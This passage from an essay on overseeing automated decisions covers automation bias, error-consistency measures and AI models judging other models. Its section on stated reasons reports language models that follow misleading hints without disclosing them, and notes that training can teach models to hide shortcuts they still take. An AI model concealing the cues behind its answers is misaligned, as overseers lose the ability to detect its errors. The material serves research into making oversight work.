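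Extra evidence costs money and takes time, and weak evidence can make decisions worse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who get computerised estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges may notice things the program has no record of, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. They may also respond to a defendant's demeanour, which can be striking but uninformative. Judges often override these programs, but there is little evidence on when doing so improves decisions. Before giving overseers an extra cue, an organisation should therefore check how well the cue indicates when the AI is wrong.

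Overseers also have to use the evidence they have. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 simulator study in which a checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. With an automated checklist, 75% of pilots complied despite contradictory cockpit indicators, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that make operators reflect before they accept a recommendation. Like the cognitive forcing designs described earlier, these tools take time and could make people reject good advice as well as bad.

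### Recording a judgment before the advice

Recording a person's judgment before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to tell whether they later agree with it independently, and researchers routinely collect such judgments. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included a procedure in which people decided in more than one step. Much of the evidence may therefore come from people who had already thought about the case before seeing the advice, whereas many overseers at work see the advice first.

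The main drawback of judging cases alone first is the added time. Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to judge a scan alone and one minute to check a program's answer. Checking the program's answers for 100 scans takes 100 minutes, and judging all of the scans alone first would add 400. Judging ten randomly chosen scans alone first would add 40 minutes. This sample would show how often the doctor and the program err together, but the other 90 patients would not have the protection of an independent judgment.

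A first judgment also does not guarantee a good final one. The pathologists had all recorded their own estimates but still abandoned 38 correct answers.

### Testing cases where the cues come apart

Routine cases may never reveal that an overseer and an AI use different cues, or that they share a bad one. In the earlier example with temperature and pulse, where the correlation was 0.8, the two readings were far apart in only about one patient in 600. A hospital could construct such cases to test its doctors instead of waiting months for enough real ones.

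A useful test would include patients whose temperature and pulse suggest opposite conclusions, and others for whom both are misleading. The program's advice should be right for some patients of each kind. If it were wrong for all of them, a doctor could get a perfect score on these patients by always rejecting the advice, without telling good advice from bad.

Experts have to write these cases and agree on the answers, which is expensive. Because the cases are constructed, the results can't show how often errors will occur in practice. Doctors who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual, but secretly planting wrong advice in real work could harm patients. Simulations and old cases with known outcomes are safer, though less realistic.

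### Measuring error overlap

An organisation that knows only the accuracy of its AI and its overseers can't tell how many of the AI's errors the overseers could catch. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which allows for the fact that two accurate judges will often both be right by chance:

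k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. The doctor and the program were each right about 80% of patients, so the expected share is 68%. k is 0 if the observed share is also 68%, 0.5 if it is 84%, and 1 if the two are wrong about exactly the same patients.

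Calculating k requires correct answers and the overseer's unaided judgments, which have to be recorded before the overseer sees the AI's advice. It also requires many cases. If a program is wrong on 5% of patients, 500 recorded judgments will include only about 25 of its errors. If the doctor made the same mistake on about half of those 25, the margin of error on that share would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. An update to the program can also make the result out of date.

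A low k isn't by itself a good reason to choose a program. A program could have a low k because it makes many mistakes that no doctor would make, and someone would then have to catch them all.

### Language models' stated reasons

An overseer can know the formula behind a collision alert. A language model gives reasons in words, and those may not be the cues that determined its answer. People's explanations can have the same problem, as when the cues the magistrates reported did not match those that predicted their decisions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models, between the concepts that most affect a model's answers and those its explanations mention. It found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful, meaning that they did not reflect what had influenced the answer.

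Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. These models write out their reasoning before answering the user. Young searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
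|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The share in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

These figures are approximate. Young counted every case in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, and some models might have given it without the hint. A keyword can also appear by chance in a long text, or be missing when the model paraphrases. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods of judging faithfulness gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so an omission doesn't prove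 that the rest of the reasoning is false.

Training can widen the gap between what models do and what they write. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

Agreement with a model's stated reasons is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a known policy. Suppose a doctor and a model both diagnose an infection and cite the patient's fever. If the model's answer came from a colleague's note in the record that says "probably infection", it adds nothing to the colleague's opinion, but the doctor could easily mistake it for an independent reading of the fever.

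Developers can test for this by changing one cue at a time. If removing the fever from the record leaves the answer unchanged but removing the note reverses it, the note mattered more for that patient. Repeating the test for many patients would estimate the model's actual policy, much as judgment analysis does for a person. The test takes many runs of the model, and the results may not hold for a new version or a different kind of patient.

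Stated evidence can still help an overseer check whether an answer is right, even if it doesn't show how the model got there. A guideline that supports a diagnosis, for example, is evidence for that diagnosis whether or not the model used the guideline. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 answers from a language model. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when the physicians changed their minds for the worse, a source usually appeared to support the model's answer.

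### When AI models do the overseeing

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers because people can't read every answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The researchers measured similarity with an extension of error consistency that also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and the probability each model assigns to each option.

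Every judge model gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

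Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves, but the explanation may be simpler. If a judge model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will mark that answer right whenever another model gives it, even without any preference for similar models. The effect on oversight is the same, because the judge approves the errors it shares with the other model.

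Using an AI judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models were older and answered multiple-choice questions, so newer ones may differ. The study also can't show that similarity causes the higher marks judges give to models like themselves, since nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

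Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar errors. A developer choosing an AI overseer could therefore do better with a somewhat less accurate model if it catches errors that a stronger one would share with the overseen model. To find out, the developer would have to test both candidates on the overseen model's mistakes, using questions with known answers.
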